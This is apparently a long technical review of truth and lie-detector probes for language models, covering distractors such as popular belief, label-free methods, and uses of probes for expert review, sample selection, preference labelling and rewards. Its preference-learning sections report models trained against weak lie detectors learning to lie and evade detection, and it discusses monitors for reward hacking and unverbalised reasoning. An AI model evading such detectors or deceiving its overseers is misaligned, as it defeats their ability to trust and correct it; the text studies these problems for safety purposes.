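The tests for text style and for agreement with a speaker are the easiest to run because they need no correct answers. Rewriting a claim in a casual tone can't change whether it is true, so a team can run the style test on the hard set and treat any large change in the score as a warning. The agreement test needs more care because a speaker's opinion can be evidence. If a naval historian says that somebody served in the Navy, the claim becomes more likely and a small rise in the score is reasonable, but if the speaker has no special knowledge, the score should barely move.

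### Negated facts and the question of belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a published truth probe, a small neural network that reads late layers, for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. After training on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions, the probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts, depending on the layer. It correctly classified only 37% to 41% of negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

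Later probes on larger models often handle negation, but the paper's conceptual argument still applies. A probe might detect that a sentence is true and commonly believed, or true and written in the style of Wikipedia, or true and easy to verify online. Any of these probes would do well on the easy set. A team can rule out some of these properties with better training data, but to separate "true" from "true and verifiable" it would need true claims that nobody can verify, and it could not label those. A probe for "true and verifiable" would give nearly every hard claim a low score, so a team that sees this pattern should suspect the probe before concluding that the hard claims are false.

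Levinstein and Herrmann also ask when a probe's output counts as the model's belief. They imagine somebody who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then reversing his answer. The forecasts draw on information from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation. The pattern in the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. The second condition matters even to a team that only wants accurate answers. If the model relies on a pattern to predict text, training has favoured keeping that pattern accurate across many subjects, which it has not done for an accidental correlation.

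Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it only predicts the next word. They say that critics who rule this out confuse a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still form beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make money. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text, but whether it does is an empirical question.

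Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. They are, roughly: accuracy (the representation is mostly right), coherence (it fits together logically), uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (it affects what the model writes). These criteria would expose a probe that merely detects negation. They are less effective at exposing one that tracks popular belief, because popular belief is accurate on easy questions, fairly coherent, and useful to any model that predicts what people write.

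### Label-free probes that found a character's opinion

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) requires a probe to treat the "yes" and "no" versions of a question as opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this requirement does not favour truth. Take any property h of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question begins with a vowel. Let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "no" version. The loss is then

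(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

which is the lowest possible value. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training will find it. Which probe the search finds depends on how strongly the model encodes each property.

Centring doesn't prevent this either. Suppose the question is whether a film review is positive, and a character called Alice gives her opinion in the prompt. Each prompt has two versions, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". Centring removes the difference between the two endings, but the model may also encode whether the answer is correct and whether it agrees with Alice. If the reviews and Alice's opinions are each evenly divided, each of these properties holds for half the examples in both versions, so both remain after centring. If the model encodes agreement with Alice more strongly than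 correctness, the principal-component method finds Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google observed this in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The label-free probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added. Next they described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted her opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews.

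In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic, but gave no opinion from her about the text in question. She sorted correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. The principal-component method still mostly gave the right answer.

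This experiment is better evidence than the one with Alice that a probe can follow a character's point of view. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when Alice's opinion appeared in the prompt, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier one.

They also tried putting different instructions before TruthfulQA questions. Telling the model to interpret each question literally raised the accuracy of the label-free methods, but a team without labels would not know which wording to choose.

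Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. Where the researchers assigned the extra word or Alice's opinion at random, neither could predict the labels. If Alice had been right about every easy review, correct labels would not have separated her opinion from the truth.

### A preference for likely text

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found a similar problem in reward models, classifiers that predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. In each of 69 combinations, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. Many results looked excellent. For example, a reward model trained on Python problems was right 84% of the time on American history.

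The researchers then wrote test cases in which the answer that followed the instruction was not the one that most resembled ordinary internet text. One instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher in cases like this. They also gave higher scores to common misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

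A simple rule, which picks whichever response the original model assigns a higher probability, reproduced many of these mistakes. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test cases and was right on only 66%. If the reward model had learned likelihood as a shortcut, it should have followed the rule more when the rule had worked well on the training data, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest, with only weak evidence, that the mistakes may instead arise because common features of internet text, such as an agreeable persona, are especially prominent in the model.

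Reading the activations helped a little. The best method, a version of difference in means, beat the likelihood rule by 12 percentage points on the 15 hardest combinations tested, using a measure that adjusts for the model's ability. The largest possible gain was about 48 points. On six of the 15 combinations, the method was close to chance or below it.

A probe can use text style as a cue. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that linked truthful output to a formal, encyclopedic tone rather than the casual tone of social media. The paper finds that models also develop a truth feature that does not depend on wording, but only after longer training. In a weaker model, style may therefore be easier for a probe to detect than truth.

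### Three challenges for easy labels and no labels

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* includes a probe trained on easy cases in its comparison. The experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without post-training:

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | Nothing |
| Asking after examples with random labels | The answer format only |
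| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own earlier answers, used as examples over several rounds |
| Random probe | Nothing |
| CCS and the principal-component method | Hard cases without labels |
| Easy-trained probe | Labelled statements that one number is larger than another |
| Joint probe | The same labelled comparisons, plus hard cases without labels |
| Ensembles | 128 or 256 random or principal-component directions, combined by weights |

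Bootstrapped prompting is similar to internal coherence maximisation but uses less compute. Methods with access to the correct labels provided upper bounds on performance. In preliminary tests, using a wider set of easy statements gave similar results to using number comparisons alone.

The researchers first tested a prominent distractor. They took school arithmetic problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results fit the idea that a distractor lowers accuracy more when the model encodes it more strongly, although nobody measured that strength separately.

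Two other tests used naturally occurring distractors. One used political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the answers from every method except the principal-component ensembles still matched political leaning better than correctness. In the other test, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, but the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Stating the desired concept in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the probes follow it.

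The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. When every arithmetic solution in training was correct, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse, as expected from the earlier warning about centring. When every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, which the researchers did not expect.

Another test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-trained probe on the 70-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the smaller model, the easy-trained probe reached only 0.67, although other methods could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

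A probe trained to compare numbers was thus useful for detecting malware, but only in the larger model. However, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so part of the 0.87 may reflect who wrote the commands. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the same experiments, also names answer length as a distractor that hurt the label-free methods on this task.

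The third challenge was a set of questions without a correct answer. The researchers mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the opinions. If G is the set of arithmetic scores and P the set of political ones, the measure of success is

relative confidence = ½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

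where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Var(G) | Var(P) | Difference between means | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.95 | Confident about arithmetic only |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.57 | Almost as confident about politics |
| 4 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.18 | Separates the two subjects |

Every method without access to the correct labels scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. Most were about as confident about contested political claims as about sums. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, while CCS had learned to tell mathematics from politics. Good results on answerable questions therefore did not guarantee that a method would be less confident on the others.

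Two choices in the study probably helped the label-free probes, and a team with a truly hard set could not make either one. The researchers picked the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified arithmetic, and they used correct labels to determine the sign of each label-free probe.

### How much combining methods helped

The study tested two ways to get more from the same data. One, the joint probe, minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard cases and the ordinary loss on the labelled easy ones. It is meant to use the hard cases to find which properties vary among them, and the easy labels to pick out the right one.

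The ensembles start from many directions, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. One version adds the directions one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the cases. This works like a majority vote, so it fails if most directions follow the same distractor. Another version gives each direction a weight proportional to

e^(10 × (AUROC on the easy set − 0.5))

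so that a direction with an easy AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

The improvements were inconsistent. Ensembles of principal components avoided following political leaning on the political statements, but they did not avoid following toxicity on the comments. On the command sequences, the joint probe was among the methods that scored 0.75 or less when nearly all the training sequences were safe. On the larger model, adding unlabelled hard cases therefore gave a worse result than easy labels alone (0.87), probably because a training set with so few malicious sequences contains little information about how they differ from safe ones.

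Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique reliably handled all three challenges. They warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because teams use these methods where they have no answers to check against. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model.

### Training cases that separate truth from its rivals

A team that suspects a particular rival can build training cases in which the rival no longer predicts the label. For popular belief, it needs four kinds of claim:

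| | Most people believe it | Most people disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Well-known fact | Surprising fact |
| **False** | Popular legend | Obvious falsehood |

If people believe half of the true claims and half of the false ones, the belief feature averages zero in both groups. In the two-feature example, the difference-in-means weights become (b, 0), so the belief feature has no effect on the probe's output, however strongly the model encodes it. For the service records, the team could show each claim to 20 members of the public before looking it up, then choose claims to fill all four groups: true and believed, true and disbelieved, false and believed, and false and disbelieved.

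This remedy requires the team to know the right answer in cases where most people are wrong. An archivist may know it, but then the team can't tell from the data whether the probe follows the truth or what archivists believe.

Matched pairs are useful for measuring the effect of belief on its own. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared false statements that a historical figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Since both kinds of statement are false, a probe that follows truth alone should score them equally.

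To test whether role-play changes what a model represents as true, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 15 historical characters. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. False statements that the character would have believed scored about 0.38 before this training and 0.43 after it, so role-play changed the scores very little. But even the earlier score was well above the average for false statements, so the probe may have responded partly to how plausible or familiar a claim sounds. The researchers note that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

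*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applies the same idea to several rivals at once, with one test set for each:

| Rival | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model expects another false answer |
| A character's belief | The prompt says that a character privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without asking the model to express this belief |
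| Following instructions | The correct answer breaks a formatting rule, such as a request for square brackets, and the wrong answer obeys it |

All eight published probes in the study failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts and answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three. Its success on the formatting test is less surprising, because the training data already separated truth from obedience. Its success on the tests of likelihood and a character's belief is better evidence that varied training cases can help with rivals to truth that they don't target directly.

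The study also shows why true and false examples should share the same context. The researchers collected answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and truthful answers from the same models in their normal role. A probe could separate these by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction, many of the published probes did worse. A team that adds a dishonest-looking prompt to its false examples should therefore add it to an equal share of the true ones.

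### Removing a known distractor

Instead of collecting new training cases, a team can try to remove the distractor from the activations. It estimates a direction u of length 1 along which the distractor varies, then replaces each list of activations x with

x − (u·x)u

Whether this works depends on which examples the team uses to estimate u. In the two-feature example, the activations are (b·t, a·h), where t is truth and h is popular belief. Truth and belief always match in the easy set, so if the team compares believed with disbelieved claims from that set, the difference points along (b, a). Removing this direction turns every easy example into (0, 0), leaving the probe nothing to learn from. If the team instead compares believed and disbelieved claims that are all false, the difference points along (0, 1), and removing it leaves (b·t, 0), which depends only on truth.

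The team must therefore name the distractor and find cases where it varies while truth stays fixed. This is easy for text style or a speaker's opinion, because the team can change either without changing the claim. For expert belief, the team needs cases where the experts were wrong. A real model may also encode the distractor along several directions. To check whether any of it remains, the team can train a new probe to predict the distractor from the cleaned activations. If this probe beats guessing on new examples, some of the distractor is still there.

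Cluster normalisation is meant to work without anyone naming the distractor. It sorts the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and centres each group separately, in the hope that the groups differ mainly in the distractor. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes* reports that it did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component method on the arithmetic problems with a professor's opinion. The method still relies on the groups corresponding to the distractor, which a team can verify only if it knows what the distractor is.

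### Abstaining when there is no definite answer

Questions without a correct answer can get extreme scores, as the political opinions did, so a team that wants the probe to abstain on them needs to train it to do so. In the study of the three challenges, a probe trained with correct labels for the arithmetic and a target of 0.5 for the political claims handled the mix of the two well. It served as an upper bound on performance because training it required someone to mark which claims had no correct answer.

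A separate classifier could do this marking, but it might learn to detect the subject instead, as CCS did when it separated mathematics from politics. The training set should therefore include both settled and unsettled claims from every subject. For example, "The senator voted against the bill" has a definite answer, while "The senator was wrong to vote against the bill" may not. For safety reports, the team could use short arguments that careful readers still disagree about after seeing all the evidence. In both cases, the labellers must be able to recognise an unsettled question.

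Uncertainty about a fact requires different examples. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing a game of chance, such as drawing a ball from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones. The statement that the ball is purple gets the label 0.4. A team can produce thousands of such labels without looking anything up, and use them to train the probe to give intermediate scores for a reason other than ambiguity. These examples help with the service records only if the model represents a stated chance the same way as its own uncertainty about a soldier. The team can test this on claims the archivist has traced.

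The tests for style and for a speaker's opinion give the team another reason to abstain. If the probe's score for a hard claim crosses the cut-off when the team rewords the claim, or when a user with no special knowledge disagrees with it, the team can withhold the verdict. This catches the probe following something other than the truth only if the team thought to vary that feature. The team should also report what share of the hard cases remains after abstention, since a probe can look very accurate when it is scored only on the questions closest to its easy set.

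## Using probe scores to flag, label and train

The more strongly a use of probe scores favours high-scoring answers, the more accurate the probe has to be on answers unlike those it was trained on. If a team uses the scores only to decide which answers an expert reads, the model still writes the same answers, and the probe's mistakes waste some of the expert's time or let some errors through. If the team trains a model on the scores, the model can learn to repeat those mistakes. Choosing the best of several answers and labelling data for later training fall between these two uses.

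### Flagging answers for expert review

Suppose a model has written 10,000 answers, of which 2% are false. A probe catches 80% of the false answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the true ones. It therefore flags

0.80 × 200 = 160 false answers and 0.05 × 9,800 = 490 true ones.

The experts have 650 answers to read, and about one in four is false. If they had read 650 answers chosen at random, they would have found about 13 false ones. Another 40 false answers remain among the 9,350 that nobody reads.

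The team measured both rates on cases with known answers. On hard answers the catch rate could really be 40%, and the experts would have trouble noticing. They would find fewer false answers among the flagged ones, but the same would happen if the model had started making fewer mistakes:

| | False answers | Catch rate | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | False answers nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
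| As expected | 200 | 80% | 160 | 490 | 40 |
| The probe is worse on hard answers | 200 | 40% | 80 | 490 | 120 |
| The model makes fewer mistakes | 100 | 80% | 80 | 495 | 20 |

The flagged answers look almost the same in the last two rows. To tell the two situations apart, the experts also have to read a random sample of unflagged answers. In a sample of 500, they would find about six false answers if the probe had become worse and about one if the model had improved. This check works only if experts can settle a hard case given enough time. If they can't, a flag is still a reason not to act on an answer, but nobody can measure the catch rate.

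A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in long answers by the open model Gemma 3 12B. Its AUROC on held-out claims was 0.94. They later ran it on a fine-tuned version of the model as it wrote, with a second probe marking where each claim began and ended. At a cut-off they had not tuned for this test, 85% of the claims the probe flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. The two results measure different things, so they don't show how much the probe's performance declined.

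Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire also suggest reserving a more resource-intensive verifier for cases where the probe is unsure. This relies on the probe's confidence being accurate. If the probe confidently rated popular beliefs as true, the verifier would never check the false ones.

AI companies already monitor activations in deployed models. At Anthropic, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of production monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools produce much richer output than a linear probe but, like a probe, they depend on the activations containing information that the model's text leaves out.

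Lindsey says such monitors are becoming more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down as they improve, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more of it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Other groups are building probes for specific kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to score well on a task.

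A probe can also back up a monitor that reads text. Suppose the text monitor misses 30% of false answers and the probe misses 50%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 15%. If the probe misses every false answer that the text monitor misses, adding it doesn't help. The team should therefore measure the probe's catch rate on the false answers that the text monitor missed.

### Choosing among samples

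In best-of-n sampling, a team can have a model write several answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest probe score. This leaves the model unchanged, but the probe affects which answers people see.

Prasad and colleagues used a probe to choose among repairs to false claims. For each false claim, the original Gemma model generated up to 256 attempts to correct or retract it. A majority vote among the attempts decided between correcting and retracting, and the probe then picked the best attempt of the winning kind. The share of successful repairs kept rising as the number of attempts increased to 256, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own attempts in writing from 1 to 10. So the model's activations contained information about the quality of repairs that its written grades did not reflect.

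Taking the highest score out of many can also turn a rare error into a common one. Imagine that 1% of a model's answers are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. The chance that at least one of them appears among n samples, and so wins, is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This probability is 1% for a single answer, 28% for 32 answers and 92% for 256. A test on single answers would make this probe look nearly perfect. Prasad and colleagues saw no such collapse, so errors of this kind must have been much rarer in their data. A team should still test its probe on cases of intermediate difficulty, with as many answers per case as it plans to sample.

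A probe that separates true claims from false ones perfectly can still show a bias when it is used to choose between answers. In the two-feature example, the probe with truth strength b = 1 and belief strength a = 0.5 classified every claim correctly, but it scores a true claim 1.25 if people believe it and only 0.75 if they disbelieve it. If a team used this probe to choose among several accurate accounts of a soldier's career, it would favour the ones with the most familiar facts. The surprising facts, which the team might most want to learn, would tend to be left out.

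### Labelling preference data

Post-training on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with a label for the better one, rewards any lie that convinces the labeller. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a probe could prevent this by showing where to spend the time of better labellers. Their method has four steps:

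1. Expensive labellers, who can recognise lies, mark a small share of the responses as truthful or deceptive. In most of the experiments this share was 5%.
2. The team trains a logistic regression probe on the model's middle-layer activations at the last token of these responses.
3. The probe scores all the other responses. The expensive labellers judge the ones it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
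4. The team trains the model on the resulting preferences.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples for this, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question. In one example, a company's AI system has a log showing that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one says everything has been working normally. A response counts as deceptive only if the text before it directly contradicts it.

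A formula stood in for the labellers. A truthful response has a value R of 1. A lie has a value of 2 if the probe misses it, because cheap labellers like it, and −1 if the probe flags it. The chance that the lie wins is

e^(R of the lie) ÷ [e^(R of the lie) + e^(R of the truth)]

which is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. If the probe catches a share d of the lies, lies win in a share 0.73(1 − d) + 0.12d of the pairs. The table compares this share with how often three of the trained models lied:

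| Training method | Probe's catch rate | Pairs in which the lie wins | Lies in the trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In on-policy training, the model writes its own responses and a reward model, trained on the preference labels, scores them. In off-policy training, the model learns directly from a fixed set of responses it did not write. In the second row, the labels favoured the truth in 62% of pairs, yet the trained model almost always lied, so the average quality of the labels is a poor guide to the result. Training against a detector can also teach a model to pass the detector instead of becoming honest.

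Cundy and Gleave found three conditions that made honesty more likely. The first was that the probe caught a high share of lies. With on-policy training, models lied in more than 85% of their responses when the probe caught less than about 75% of lies. The researchers recommend using a probe that catches more than 90%.

The second was keeping the model close to its starting point. On-policy training maximised

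reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's choice of words has moved from that of a reference model. The reference here was the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. With a catch rate of about 70%, a larger β brought the share of lies down towards zero. With a catch rate of about 90%, β mattered much less.

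The third was off-policy training, which kept the share of lies below 25% at realistic catch rates. However, it usually produces less capable models than on-policy training. A large β limits how much a model can learn, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong regularisation is practical for the most advanced models, because developers have been using ever smaller values of β. A higher catch rate is therefore the most attractive of the three, but a team needs correct labels to measure it on a hard set.

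All of this comes from one dataset and from models with one to eight billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide which responses were lies, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

### Larger models and borrowed detectors

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, with on-policy training on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. The same β lets some models change more than others, so the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 0.15 in every model.

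When the probe caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. A lie counted as undetected if the probe scored it below 0.999, a cut-off so high that the figures probably include some lies the labelling step would have flagged. The downward trend was robust at catch rates of 80% or more, even without the largest model, which had few training runs. The trend was uncertain at lower catch rates, and the Qwen results were noisier.

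Better detection explains only part of the trend. The larger models were also more honest after the first round of fine-tuning, before on-policy training began. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the effect of this starting honesty with the effect of the strength of the reward model's preference for undetected lies. The two effects did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 sets of experiments. At catch rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, which worked against the improvement.

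The study also tested a cheaper version that rejects every flagged response, so it needs no expensive labellers once the probe is trained. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, both versions ended with roughly 10% to 20% undetected lies when the catch rate was at least 90%.

In the main experiments, the probe learned from labelled examples of the same dataset on which the team then used it. That tests whether a few expensive labels can replace many, not whether easy labels can replace hard ones. The experiments with borrowed detectors are a closer test. In these, the researchers trained the probe either on MASK, a dataset of 1,000 situations that put a model under pressure to lie, or on 612 simple true and false statements. The borrowed detectors led to about as few undetected lies as the original ones, but they raised many more false alarms. The last column below applies the false-alarm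 rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured at a 90% catch rate to the 9,800 true answers from the review example:

| Model family | Probe's training data | False-alarm rate | True answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same dataset | 0.3% | 29 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 363 |
| Llama | Simple statements | 14% | 1,372 |
| Qwen | Same dataset | 1.9% | 186 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 4,214 to 6,566 |

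With the MASK probe on Qwen, the experts would have to read about half of everything the model wrote, so the probe would save them little work. They would at least notice the problem, because a rise in false alarms, unlike a fall in the catch rate, shows up in the number of flagged answers.

A change of author can cause the same problem as a change of dataset. When the researchers trained the probe on text by other models and used it on responses by the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses when set to catch a high share of the untruthful ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to match the probe's training data to the data they will use it on before investing in larger models. A team that trains a probe on easy cases can match the hard cases in author, length and format, but not in difficulty.

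They also point out that the lies in their study are easy to find without a probe. The prompt always contains the facts that a lie contradicts, so a monitor that reads the text would do better. The study doesn't include the harder and more relevant case, which is a lie about something that only the model has information about.

### The probe as a reward

Serving directly as a reward puts the most pressure on a probe, because every training step moves the model towards responses that score higher. Prasad and colleagues did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. Their pipeline works as follows:

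1. **Collect labels.** Gemma answers questions about subjects such as biology, law and history at length. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the claims that someone could check and uses web search to decide which are hallucinations.
2. **Train two probes to find false claims.** One marks where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the chance that the claim is false.
3. **Ask for a repair.** When the second probe fires, the model sees the claim again in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.
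4. **Score the repair.** Gemini also labels a set of repairs, and the researchers train one probe to score retractions and another to score corrections. During training, the reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma model, one for whether the text is readable and one for whether it stays on topic.
5. **Update the model.** Reinforcement learning makes high-reward repairs more likely. It ran for 360 steps, with an adjustment that aimed for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions.

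A frozen copy of the original model processes each repair, and the probes score the repair from the copy's activations, not from those of the model in training. A change in the trained model's weights can therefore affect the reward only by changing what that model writes. Prasad and colleagues say that this safeguard worked in their experiment but that further training might overcome it.

With the best of 32 repairs, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The reduction has three parts:

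| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model wrote fewer hallucinations to begin with | 10 |
| Putting repairs into the answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The repairs themselves removed hallucinations | 13 |

Only the first part comes from the trained model writing on its own. The other two need the probes to keep running while the model answers. With the same monitoring and with repairs inserted in its answers, but no reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31%. Flagging and repair alone could therefore produce more than half of the total effect, without training the model on the probe's scores.

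The monitoring also leaves many errors in place. The probes caught 56 of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model wrote. Best-of-32 repairs corrected about 12 of those 56, retracted about 20 and left about 24 unresolved.

A model could reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims, so the researchers counted them. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With repairs placed in the text, the number fell about 7%, to 59.1, which is too small a change to explain the 58% reduction in hallucinations. Gemini rated the trained model's answers above the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so overall quality seems to have stayed the same. Scores on standard tests also changed little.

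Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the grader the probes imitated, Gemini with web search, would have cost $344,064 for the same steps, about 90 times as much.

This saving is the experiment's main achievement. The labels came from Gemini, a stronger model that could look things up, so the probes made existing supervision cheaper but did not extend it to claims nobody could check. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same procedure. If it systematically accepted some kind of false claim, the probes could learn to accept it too, and the evaluation would count it as correct. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this, which helps with errors a careful person can find.

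To test easy-to-hard generalisation on the service records, a team could label only claims about soldiers whose details can be checked with a quick web search, and train the reward probes on those labels. They could then use the probes to train the model on questions about all soldiers, and compare its answers about the obscure ones with the archivist's records. This would show whether the model had become more accurate or only more likely to say what the probes scored highly.

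The team would need those records because the reward probes can no longer show whether the model has become more accurate. Training has favoured responses that these probes score highly, so we should expect high scores afterwards either way. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping additional monitors out of the training process. A second probe can be one of these monitors, but it may share the reward probes' mistakes if it learned from the same easy labels. The archivist's records don't have this weakness, provided that the team hasn't used them to choose the reward, the layer or the point at which training stopped.

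## Deciding whether to trust the probe where nobody can check

The archivist's records let a team test its probe on soldiers whom ordinary labellers can't look up. But the team also wants verdicts on soldiers the archivist can't trace, who may also be harder for the model. A man whose papers survive in an archive is more likely to appear in the local histories and family websites that end up in training data. The probe could judge 90% of the traced soldiers correctly and do little better than guessing on the untraced ones.

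A probe is most useful where people can't check its outputs, but nobody can measure its accuracy there. Mallen and colleagues chose questions with known answers because they couldn't have measured progress in a field where experts struggle.

### Training proxies and two ways out

Bowkis and colleagues describe this difficulty for AI agents that do safety research. They distinguish the true task, which people want the agent to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both require understanding how models behave, so skill at one might carry over to the other. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still design poor experiments.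 To find out, people would have to judge the experiments, which they can't do reliably. The argument applies equally to probes, where the proxy is sorting easy claims and the true task is sorting hard ones.

Bowkis and colleagues see two solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict, rather than measure, how performance on the proxy will carry over. No current theory does this for probes. The theorem of Somerstep and colleagues, for instance, assumes that training and test questions come from the same distribution.

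The other option is to get better at evaluating the true task. People could split a long safety report into parts and judge each one. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, such as how much people can infer about the real model from an experiment on a purpose-built one. The uncertainties in different parts are also linked, so people can't simply combine the verdicts. Splitting the report still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

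If people can evaluate hard cases this way, they don't strictly need the probe. But careful evaluation takes a lot of work, so a team could evaluate a few hundred cases and use them to check a probe that scores the rest.

Until one of these approaches works, a team has to test its probe on substitute questions, which are hard for somebody but have answers that are known or later become known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and research questions settled after a model's training data ends.

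### Questions that experts can settle

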